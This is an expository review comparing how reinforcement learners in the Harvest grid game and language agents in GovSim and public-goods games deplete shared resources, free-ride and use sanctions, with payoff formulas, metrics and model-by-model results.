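# Commons collapse, free-riding and sanctions in reinforcement learners and language agents: a comparison

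## Shared resources, public goods and two kinds of artificial agent

A group can use up a resource its members all need, or fail to contribute enough to a benefit they all want, even when every member would be better off if everyone used less or contributed. Economists, ecologists and psychologists have studied such failures among people for decades. In 2017 computer scientists began to study them in reinforcement learners, agents whose neural networks train by trial and error on their own reward over many plays of one game. From 2024 on, researchers ran similar experiments with language agents, which use a language model to choose actions based on a text description of the situation. Researchers in both areas borrowed their games and much of their vocabulary from the studies of people.

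Fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins are common-pool resources. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines these as resources where keeping users out is costly and whatever one user takes is no longer available to others. A public good is also open to everyone, but one person's use need not leave less for others. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of public radio. Anyone can listen whether or not they pledge money, and in a large audience one pledge makes no real difference to the station. A listener who enjoys the broadcasts without pledging is free-riding.

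Some writers use "free-riding" more broadly. Ostrom and her co-authors also count overuse of a shared resource as free-riding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* treats the ruin of a commons as one kind of free rider problem, because each user has an incentive not to contribute by using less. The narrow sense works better for comparing experiments, since taking too many fish and paying too little into a pot are different acts for an agent to learn or reason about.

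Commons problems and public goods problems are both social dilemmas. In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) gave the standard definition: each individual earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all earn more if all cooperate than if all defect. Dawes divided experimental games with this pattern into "take some" games, which resemble a commons, and "give some" games, which resemble a public good.

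### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's evidence

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Because each added animal leaves its owner better off, every herdsman keeps adding them until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He proposed private property or, for things like air and water that are hard to fence, coercion agreed to by most of the people affected.

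Dawes corrected the arithmetic in a footnote. If the total harm were only −1, the extra animal would just move wealth from the other herdsmen to its owner. In a true dilemma, the harm must exceed the gain. Suppose ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull, and an eleventh bull brings every animal down to 900 pounds. The herdsman who added it now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800. The other nine have lost 100 pounds each, so the total weight of cattle on the pasture falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

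Dietz and colleagues point out that Hardin's conclusion also depends on the assumptions that self-interest is the herdsmen's only motive and that communication, trust and binding agreements are missing or do not work. Ostrom and colleagues accept that valuable resources degrade when nobody holds enforced rights over them. But they report that Hardin's prediction fails when people can talk, sanction one another or make new rules, both in the field and in the laboratory.

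One of their cases is a grassland spanning northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group property and seasonal movements, and about a tenth of the Mongolian grassland had degraded. About three-quarters had degraded on the Russian side, where the state had imposed collective farms, and more than a third on the Chinese side, which had gone through collectives and then a division into household plots. The collectives also brought permanent settlement, so property was not the only difference.

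In Nepal, government-owned irrigation systems delivered less water to the farmers at the far end than farmer-run systems did, after researchers controlled for system size, slope, variation in farmers' incomes and other sources of water. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable." Hardin later narrowed his claim of inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged commons" in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, and mentioned English pastures that survived because custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals.

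### The payoff of a public-goods game

In the laboratory, a public good usually takes the form of a pot of tokens. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language agents the standard version, in which player *i* earns

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

Here *e* is the endowment each player receives at the start of a round, *c* is what a player contributes to the pot, α is the factor by which the experimenter multiplies the pot, and *N* is the number of players. Each player keeps whatever it did not contribute and receives an equal share of the multiplied pot.

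Their experiment had 7 agents, each with 20 tokens, and a multiplier of 1.6. The earnings below assume that all seven share one pot and that each gives either everything or nothing.

| Full contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32.0 | – | 224 |
| 6 | 27.4 | 47.4 | 212 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 24.6 | 152 |
| 0 | – | 20.0 | 140 |

Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but the giver gets back only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, and so loses about 0.77 whatever the others do. If one player stops contributing while the other six contribute in full, that player gains 15.4 tokens and the other six together lose 27.4, and this game meets both of Dawes's conditions.

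They hold only while the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players, *N*. Below 1, contributing wastes tokens. Above *N*, the giver gets back more than each token contributed, so the dilemma disappears. Group size mattered in this experiment because the agents first chose between two groups, each with its own pot, and only one group allowed rewards and punishments. In a group of three, the giver gets back 0.53 of each token, while an agent alone in a group gets back 1.6. The paper's totals are 52 tokens for full cooperation and 40 for universal free-riding because they include a separate 20-token allowance for sanctions (rewarding or punishing other agents).

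The shared pot in a public goods game starts afresh each round. In a commons, the damage carries over because fish caught today do not breed, so the next round starts with a smaller stock. An agent in a fishery has to consider the future as well as its neighbours' actions, and a model that plays one game well may therefore still fail at the other.

Games on a grid, where an agent walks about and picks apples, have no explicit payoff formula and no move labelled "cooperate." In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues extended the definition of a social dilemma to cover them. They sort policies, the rules that turn what an agent sees into what it does, by some measured behaviour. For example, a policy counts as cooperation if its aggressiveness is below one threshold and as defection if it is above another. The researchers then work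 out the long-run payoffs when such policies meet and check whether they form a social dilemma. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such games covering both public goods and common-pool resources, keeps this approach. Its conditions include that cooperation by everyone must yield a higher payoff than defection by everyone, and a higher payoff than cooperating while everyone else defects. What counts as defection therefore depends partly on where the researchers set the thresholds, which they don't need to do when an agent simply names a number of tokens.

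### How each kind of agent comes to an action

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the apple-picking grid game that later researchers called Harvest. A reinforcement learner in this game receives no verbal instructions, so it isn't told the rules or warned that apples can run out.

At each step the agent receives a coloured image of part of the grid, reaching 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, in which it appears blue and the other agents red. From this image, its network estimates how much reward will follow if the agent now takes each of eight possible actions: a step in any of four directions, a turn to the left or right, standing still, or firing a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it acts at random,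 which it does all the time at the start of training and about a tenth of the time by the end.

After each move, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that the old estimate moves closer to the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next image. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an apple now, and one 500 steps away less than 1 per cent. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a shortage half an episode ahead hardly affects the estimates.

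Training runs for thousands of episodes. All the agents learn at the same time, each from its own experience and reward, so the situation each one faces keeps shifting as the others change. They start with untrained networks and have learned nothing from text. Perolat and colleagues stress that the agents cannot bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official. Reinforcement learners of this kind come close to meeting Hardin's assumptions by design, because training reinforces only behaviour that raises their own reward and they have no means of making a promise.

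A language agent begins with instructions. In their prompt, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues first tell the agent that it is taking part in a public goods game and give it the payoff formula. They then provide its total so far, its own choices, stated reasons and results from up to five past rounds, and an anonymous record of what the others did. They ask for a contribution and a brief reason. A program extracts the number from the model's reply and calculates everyone's payoff, and the result goes into the next prompt.

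The model's weights stay the same throughout. Anything the agent learns during the game exists only in the text of its history, which covers only the last five rounds. The program also reshuffles the agents' labels every round, so no agent can identify the one that free-rode in the previous round. The agents cannot send messages, though language agents in other experiments can.

Reinforcement learners get far more experience in the game than language agents do. A reinforcement learner has taken about 3 million steps by its 3,000th episode, while a language agent in the public-goods experiment makes 15 contributions before the game ends. A collapse among reinforcement learners may be a stage that further training reverses, as Perolat and colleagues found. When language agents fail, the failure reflects the prompt and how the developer trained the model.

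That earlier training is the other large difference. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, and Dietz and colleagues rank Hardin's article among the most cited scientific papers of the second half of the twentieth century. The training text therefore very probably includes the tragedy of the commons, its usual remedies and the textbook analysis of the public-goods game. An agent running on OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, used the vocabulary of the research literature when it explained that its "optimal strategy" was "to free-ride." Likewise, an agent that contributes generously may have worked out that the group gains, or it may be repeating what people in such stories ought to do.

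The experimenters also deliberately did not state a goal for the agent, although the prompt for choosing a group includes the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy." Dawes distinguished the payoffs in a game from the players' utilities. If players care about fairness or about each other, a game whose payoffs form a dilemma may not be a dilemma for them. For a reinforcement learner trained on its own apples, payoff and utility are the same because the experimenter set the reward. Nobody has set a language agent's utility, so the payoff table shows only what a self-interested player would do. Part of the experiment's purpose is to find out whether the model behaves that way.

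### Four measures of a group

An individual's reward is a poor guide to the state of a commons. Agents can become more skilful at harvesting and end up with fewer apples, because skilful harvesters empty the grid sooner. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures for the group as a whole, each averaged over episodes:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T} \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_{i} R^i}$$

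$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i \qquad P = \frac{NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I(o_t^i)}{T}$$

*N* is the number of agents, *T* the number of steps in an episode, and *R* an agent's total reward over the episode.

Efficiency, *U*, is the reward that the whole group collects per step. It takes no account of who gets it.

Equality, *E*, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that compares every agent's total with every other's. Equal totals give a score of 1. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, the score is 1/12, or about 0.08. In the public-goods example above, one free-rider among six contributors gives 0.92. If nobody contributes, the score is again 1, because everyone is equally badly off. A high score therefore indicates a good outcome only when efficiency is also high.

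Sustainability, *S*, is the average across agents of *t*, the average step at which one agent collects its apples. Steady harvesting through a 1,000-step episode gives an *S* near 500. If agents harvest steadily but strip the grid bare by step 500, *S* is about 250. *S* therefore measures the health of the stock indirectly, through the timing of the harvest rather than the number of apples left.

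Peace, *P*, is the average number of agents in play. The indicator *I* equals 1 while an agent is sitting out after a hit from the beam. Twelve agents that never fire score 12. Each hit removes one agent for 25 of the 1,000 steps, which lowers the score by 0.025. The measure applies only to games with such a beam. Later experimenters applied some of the other measures to language agents.

### Three grades of agreement

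If reinforcement learners and language agents both empty a fishery, the two experiments agree in outcome. They agree in cause only if both groups emptied it for the same reason. The causes would differ if, for example, one group had learned that fast harvesting is rewarded while the other had miscalculated how quickly fish breed. The experiments agree in response if the same change, such as adding more agents or allowing punishment, shifts both groups' behavior in the same direction.

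Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared language agents with human players and found similar contributions but very different uses of punishment and reward. In an earlier experiment of the same design, people contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average. Agents running on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7. In both cases, nearly all the players ended up in the group that allowed sanctions. But people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the Llama agents gave roughly one punishment for every 17 rewards.

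Agreement in outcome is the easiest to find but the weakest evidence, because a commons either lasts or collapses, and two unrelated processes will often match by chance. Agreement in cause is the hardest to establish, because a reinforcement learner gives no reasons and the reasons a language agent writes down may not be what produced its choice. Agreement in response is easier to establish than agreement in cause, because an experimenter can change one feature of both games and watch what the agents do. If a finding is described only as having "reappeared," the agreement is in outcome alone.

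## How reinforcement learners deplete a shared resource

The twelve reinforcement learners in the Harvest experiment by Perolat and colleagues began by moving at random. As they trained, their harvest fell to less than half as many apples per episode as they had collected at the start. The harvest recovered with more training because the agents learned to shoot one another out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment.

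### How the apples grow back

An agent earns one point for each apple it walks onto. At every step, the chance that a new apple grows in an empty spot where apples can grow depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it. Apples regrow more slowly in the *SocialJax* version of the game than in the original.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 | Chance of regrowth per step, *SocialJax* |
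|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Under the 2017 rules, an empty spot with three apples around it refills after 20 steps on average. If an agent eats one of the three, the average wait rises to 100 steps. Once agents clear a whole patch, it stays bare until the grid resets at the end of the episode.

The agents' discount of 0.99 per step puts a price on that delay. If a spot refills with probability *p* at each step, its next apple is worth this much to an agent that is certain to collect it as soon as it grows:

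$$V(p) = \frac{0.99\,p}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - p)}$$

At a chance of 0.05, the future apple is worth about 0.83 of an apple now, and at 0.01 it is worth about 0.50. A lone agent that eats one of the three apples therefore loses about 0.33 of an apple at every empty spot where the count drops from three to two. In a group, the eater keeps the whole gain but bears only part of this loss, like Hardin's herdsman. If twelve agents are equally likely to reach the new apple first, the eater bears a twelfth of the loss, or about 0.03, and the other eleven bear the rest.

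In earlier laboratory games of this kind, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's score, but the target misses whatever it would have picked while it is gone, and the shooter loses the time it spends chasing and aiming. They considered this more realistic than a fine because the penalty affects play and not just the scores.

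### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues divide training into three phases, which they call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

During the naivety phase, which lasts until about episode 900, the agents start by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they run into. This leaves enough apples for the stock to stay healthy throughout the episode, and the group's harvest is already close to its peak. The agents gradually learn to head for the densest patches of apples. They also stop firing the beam, since hitting a rival brings no benefit while apples are plentiful.

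The collapse then comes quickly. All twelve agents have become good at finding and eating apples, and together they eat them faster than the apples can regrow. At the worst point, the grid is bare by about step 500, and the agents have nothing to collect for the rest of the episode. The training algorithm works as intended for each agent, but learning lowers everyone's returns because all the agents improve at once.

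Recovery starts at about episode 1500. The agents learn that when apples are scarce, hitting a rival leaves more for the shooter. With further training, they also begin to fire when apples are more plentiful. Peace, the average number of agents in play, falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rise to slightly above their original levels.

The fighting helps because it reduces the number of harvesters. Suppose each of the twelve agents takes ten hits in an episode of 1,000 steps. Each then misses 250 steps, so on average nine agents are harvesting instead of twelve. The apples have more time to regrow, and the remaining agents are less likely to strip the grid even if none of them holds back.

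### Changing the company, the beam and the map

Several further experiments tested this explanation. In the simplest, a single agent trained alone on a small map where even a random player would sometimes eat every apple and so ruin its own supply. The agent's returns rose steadily, and it came close to learning the best possible route. The learning algorithm can therefore produce sustainable harvesting when the agent that spares an apple also collects what grows from it. The comparison is imperfect because the twelve agents played on a much larger map, which Perolat and colleagues had designed so that one agent could not strip it of apples but several easily could.

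A second experiment kept the twelve agents and the large map but disabled the beam. Sustainability was considerably lower than with the beam, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. This is the best evidence that the recovery depended on removing rivals, because the agents would not have needed a beam to learn from the collapse and harvest more slowly.

Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a small part of the map, drove the others away and harvested there without exhausting the apples. It earned more than the other eleven, who roamed more widely and depleted most of the remaining map. Like the lone agent, it could expect to eat what it left to grow. The territory it held by force resembled private property, which Hardin had proposed as a remedy for the tragedy of the commons.

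To see whether this could happen when every agent had a beam, the researchers built maps divided into regions. On two of the maps, each region had a single entrance, which made it easier to defend. A third map had extra entrances, and a fourth had no interior walls. Rewards were more unequal where agents could more easily keep others out, because the first agent to learn how to hold a region could take most of the apples for a long time.

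The other agents eventually caught up with the first one to learn when the regions were equally productive, but they never did on the map where one region's apples were denser and so grew faster. On maps that were harder to defend, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

### What the Schelling diagram showed

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows the incentives in a group where each player chooses between two options and each player's payoff depends on how many others choose each one. The horizontal axis gives the number of players choosing one option. One curve shows the average payoff from that option, a second shows the average payoff from the other, and a third shows the average for the whole group. If one option's curve lies above the other's at every point, that option is dominant, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do.

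Harvest has no such pair of moves, so Perolat and colleagues treated a whole trained policy as a single choice, with one policy that used the beam and another that did not. They then simulated groups with different mixtures of the two and recorded the average returns.

After 3,000 episodes of training, tagging (hitting another agent with the beam) was dominant, meaning that a tagger earned more than a non-tagger in every mix of the two. The equilibrium, where no agent gains by switching, was therefore a group made up entirely of taggers. But the group as a whole did best with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Some tagging helped the group by easing the dilemma over apples, but each agent's own incentive led to more tagging than was good for the group, which created a second dilemma.

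The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, if one agent switched from tagging to not tagging, everyone else's returns fell. After 3,000 episodes, once a group had more than five non-taggers, the same switch raised the remaining taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This is probably because an agent that does not tag is easier to keep out of a territory but still competes for the apples elsewhere.

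*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) also found that an agent can benefit from removing a rival. It tested a two-agent version of Harvest in which agents lose 0.01 points per step. An agent that kept stunning the other and harvested alone earned about 0.9 points per step. Its victim spent most of the time stunned and lost about 0.01 points per step.

*SocialJax* drew a different kind of Schelling diagram for Harvest, in which cooperators were trained on the group's total reward and defectors only on their own. On the open map, an agent did better to cooperate if all the others cooperated, and better to defect if some of them defected. A single defector did severe damage, because it ate the last apple in patches that the cooperators had deliberately preserved. Defection was therefore not dominant in this comparison, although tagging was dominant in the 2017 comparison.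 The shape of the dilemma depends partly on which two policies researchers compare.

### What the model left out

Perolat and colleagues note that their agents cannot reason about one another's thoughts. The agents also cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to officials, though negotiation is central to most accounts of how human communities manage a commons. The experiment also concerns only how agents divide what a resource yields. Agents in Harvest can damage the stock by overeating, but they cannot work to build it up, whereas farmers can maintain an irrigation canal.

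Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons, and note that nonhuman organisms also manage it. Their results support this if sustaining a commons only means making the apples last. The agents in Harvest kept the apples growing through constant fighting, and on some maps one agent took far more than the rest. The farmers and herders whom Ostrom and colleagues describe relied instead on shared rules about who could use a resource and when.

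### Harvest experiments since 2017

Later papers often present the three phases of exploration, tragedy and maturity as the normal course of learning in Harvest. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) calls this sequence typical, citing earlier work. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, give the same account, including the final phase, in which agents use the beam to reduce the number of harvesters. New training runs with self-interested agents have reproduced the collapse, but the recovery is much harder to find in them.

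The closest recent repetition is Wu and Silva's own comparison group of ten independent agents, which learned by the same basic method as the agents of 2017 and had a beam that temporarily removed its target. Averaged over ten runs, an agent's return peaked at about 67 apples per episode early in training and then fell to about 50. Sustainability, the average step at which agents collected their apples, fell from about 480 to 260 in episodes of 1,000 steps. Wu and Silva report no later recovery, although training continued for 10,000 episodes, more than six times as long as the agents of 2017 needed before their harvest began to improve. (The main experiment added a reputation system, which did prevent the collapse.)

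Other groups of self-interested agents also did badly:

- In *SocialJax*, agents trained on their own rewards scored 67 on the open map, against 420 for agents trained on a common reward. They left about one apple on the map, while the others left about 24. Dividing the map into rooms hardly helped the self-interested agents, which scored 71 with one entrance per room and 69 with two.
- Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven independent agents. They collected half as much as agents that also valued their neighbours' outcomes, and those agents ate their apples four times later in the episode on average.
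- Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found that even two selfish agents were enough. Their joint reward rose to a peak, then dropped and settled at a lower level, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode.

One reason the recovery is missing is probably that most of these experiments changed what the beam does. In the games that Mohamed and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used, a hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, but the target stays in play. In *SocialJax*, the target reappears elsewhere on the map. Neither kind of hit takes a harvester out of the game for long, so shooting cannot slow the harvesting of apples as it did in 2017.

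This does not explain Wu and Silva's result, because their beam did remove its targets. Their agents could see only five squares in each direction, compared with 20 squares ahead in the original, which may have made it harder to spot rivals and defend a territory. The map and the number of agents also differed. Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them the recovery depends on.

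A commons can also recover with little or no shooting. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested methods designed to make agents' rewards fairer. Early in training, the apples ran out sooner as the agents got better at harvesting, as in the original experiment. Later, the apples lasted until the end of the episode, and under most of the methods the agents fired less and less. But a fairness objective gives agents a reason for restraint that self-interested learners do not have.

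In a simpler setting, self-interested learners have sustained a shared resource without a beam for temporarily removing rivals. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery in which each agent chose how hard to fish and saw only its own previous effort and reward. Four agents, each fishing at about 40 per cent of full effort, learned to sustain a stock that all-out fishing would have destroyed. Groups of 32 and 64 failed whenever the stock was small enough for all-out fishing to exhaust it.

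The larger groups succeeded under some of these conditions when Danassis and colleagues showed every agent the same repeating sequence of numbers, which had no built-in connection to the fish. The agents used the numbers as a schedule. In one group of four, two agents learned to fish on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth, so only half the group was fishing at any time.

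## How language agents deplete a shared resource

Language agents in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a text game, can read in their instructions how fast the resource grows back, whereas reinforcement learners in Harvest have to learn from experience that apples can run out. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran GovSim with leading language models of the time, and most groups still used up the resource within the first two months of a possible twelve.

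### A lake that doubles every month

In the main version of GovSim, five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the program removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one unit at a time at random until none are left. It then reveals what each agent caught, and the agents discuss the month in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and no one can catch any more.

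Piatti and colleagues tell each agent that a ton of fish earns $1,000 and that its goal is to make as much money as it can over many months. The rules give no end date, so an agent can't plan to empty the lake in the final month. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds who graze flocks on a shared pasture and one with factory owners who pollute a shared river, whose clean water doubles each month.

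The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves the stock no smaller in the next month. For a stock of *h* tons, it is

$$f(h) = \max\{x : \min(100,\ 2(h - x)) \ge h\} = \frac{h}{2}$$

Half the fish can go each month because the other half double. With a full lake, five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely.

Suppose one agent takes 12 tons while the others take 10. Its extra 2 tons would have doubled to 4 by the next month, so the group must then catch 4 tons less to refill the lake. If all five share the cut equally, the agent that overfished gives up 0.8 tons and is still 1.2 tons ahead. An agent with the lake to itself would gain 2 tons and lose 4, so it would have no reason to overfish.

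If nobody cuts back, small excesses grow quickly. The table gives the stock at the start of each month.

| Month | All five take 10 | One takes 12, four take 10 | All five take 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 72 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If all five agents take 12 tons a month, they try to take 60 tons in the third month, but only 40 are left. Once they have taken those, each agent has caught 32 tons, 2 more than if they had all kept to 10 tons a month. Had they kept to 10, each would have caught another 90 tons over the next nine months.

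### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran every model five times in each of the three versions. (They report testing fifteen models but list sixteen.) Only five models ever kept a resource going for the full twelve months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
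| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The other eleven models sustained the fishery for less than two months on average. Many groups took all 100 tons in the first month, which gave each agent 20 tons on average instead of the 120 it could have caught over a year. They did so before their first discussion, so poor negotiation cannot explain these groups' failure.

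Among the stronger models, success depended heavily on the scenario. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four runs out of five but lost the river in the first month of every run, although both scenarios used the same numbers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery was easier for most models because it involves only one quantity, fish, while the other scenarios require an agent to relate two, such as sheep and grass.

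They then removed the discussion for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Overuse, measured as the share of individual harvests above the sustainable limit, rose by about 22 percentage points on average. In most conversations in the main experiment, the agents had agreed to keep harvests at or below that limit, which is probably why talking reduced overuse.

Removing discussion had a weaker effect on survival. Groups without it lasted about a month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o groups sustained the fishery for all twelve months with or without discussion, although their overuse rose from almost nothing to 32 per cent of harvests without it. On the river, however, GPT-4o groups lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without.

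### What the models got wrong

Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they could not predict how greedy harvests would affect the group over time. To test this, they gave each model four kinds of short problem outside the game, 150 of each, and compared the scores with how long the model's groups had survived. The second column below gives R², the share of the variation in survival time between models that a test's scores account for. The last two columns give two models' scores in the fishery version of each test.

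| Task | R² with survival time | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock from everyone's catch | 0.69 | 16% | 74% |
| Choose a catch, with no discussion | 0.92 | 4% | 53% |
| Calculate the sustainable catch, assuming equal catches | 0.76 | 100% | 97% |
| Calculate the sustainable catch without that assumption | 0.82 | 76% | 100% |

The figure of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because the test problem is almost the same question that agents answer at the start of each month in the game, with a different amount of fish in the lake. Models that overfish on the test will naturally overfish in the game. The eleven weakest models all scored below 10 per cent on this test and survived for less than two months, so the remaining five largely determine how well the line fits. The result shows that the outcome depended mainly on each agent's own choice of catch,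 but it doesn't explain that choice.

Llama-3-70B could calculate a sustainable catch but seldom used that calculation when choosing how much to take. When Piatti and colleagues asked it for the largest catch that every fisherman could take without shrinking the stock, it was right every time. When they asked how much it would catch, it stayed within that limit only 4 per cent of the time, and all of its groups in the game collapsed in the first month. Weaker models, such as Mistral-7B, could rarely do the calculation. A one-sentence reminder of the limit helped many models last longer, which fits both kinds of failure.

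### Alone and in a group

On the second test, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30 per cent of the time, averaged over the three stories, although one version of GPT-4 reached 66 per cent in the fishery. Piatti and colleagues describe the test as a choice made in isolation, so the results can be compared with those of Perolat and colleagues, whose lone reinforcement learner learned to harvest without ruining its own supply.

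In both experiments, groups emptied their commons, but probably for different reasons. The reinforcement learners could learn restraint, but restraint stopped benefiting an agent once others could take whatever it spared. Most language models showed little restraint even when they answered on their own. The reinforcement learners ran out of apples only after they had become skilled harvesters, whereas many groups of language agents emptied the lake with their first decision, before they could have learned anything from one another's behaviour.

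The comparison has a weakness, however, because the lone reinforcement learner had no rivals, while the language model's instructions still describe four other fishermen on the lake, even though it cannot talk to anyone. A model that names a large catch may have miscalculated, or it may have predicted that the others would take the fish and tried to take its share first. Piatti and colleagues did not run a version in which one agent owned the whole lake, which would have separated these explanations.

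### Newer models in the commons

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) still found a gap between stronger and weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery for twelve months, while GPT-4o-mini failed. More recent models have done much better on a lake of the original size. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave eight models a fishery with the original capacity and growth rule, but each agent needed 7 tons per round and left the game for good if its catch and savings fell short. The five agents together needed 35 tons, well within the 50 the lake could supply.

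Rehm mainly studies agents that write their own laws, but the comparison groups could only fish and talk. Of these groups, 72.5 per cent lasted all twelve rounds with at least one agent left, compared with 20 per cent across all sixteen models in the original fishery.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Average number of agents left at round 12 | Rounds with a total catch above 50 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
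| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 4.6 | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 4.0 | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 3.8 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 3.0 | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.0 | 100% |

The cost of living may explain some of the improvement, since it gives agents an obvious and safe number to choose. Agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini caught exactly 7 tons each per round on average. With five runs per model, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but Claude Haiku 4.5 stands out because its groups overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average, much like the weaker models of 2024.

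Mistral Large 3 had the opposite problem. Its groups never overfished, yet on average more than three of the five agents had dropped out by the end because they could not cover their needs. A commons can therefore last while most of its users drop out, and these runs would look successful if judged only by the resource's survival rate.

Groups also overfish differently now. A typical failure of the weaker models in GovSim was that one agent caught more than the whole group could safely take. Rehm found that this almost never happened in the newer groups, which failed when several moderate catches added up to too much. They also struggled in a version where the lake's capacity fell to 65 tons. The sustainable catch ended up at 32.5 tons, slightly less than five agents needed, and only 20 per cent of the groups lasted twelve rounds.

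At least one recent model still does badly when the discussion is removed. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without it, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 50 games for each of the three stories. With an ordinary prompt to reason and then act, the resource lasted just over three of the twelve rounds on average (26.5 per cent). The fishery again lasted longest and the river collapsed soonest.

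Yuan and colleagues then changed how the agents reasoned. Three of their prompts had each agent predict what the others would do or intend, and the resource lasted for 16, 32 and 47 per cent of the game. Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent which expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This may explain the 16 per cent result, but under the other two prompts the resource lasted longer than it did under the ordinary prompt.

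A fourth prompt worked far better, and the resource lasted 85 per cent of the game. It led each agent to recognise that whatever one takes is lost to the rest, and to work out a separate share for each agent. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in which agents consider whether they are competing for the same resource, the figure fell to 58 per cent. They report that the agents then divided the full stock between them instead of the part they could safely harvest. With a full lake, each agent would take 20 tons instead of 10, and the fish would be gone in one round.

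### Overuse by agents that cannot talk

Such a mistake is easy to spot in the fishery because of its simple doubling rule. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a more complicated resource and calculated how self-interested players would use it. Each of four agents runs a household that produces electricity by day and needs more than its own supply at night. The agents can draw on a shared reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full. They are asked to keep their own households supplied for as long as the game lasts and warned that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity. They cannot communicate.

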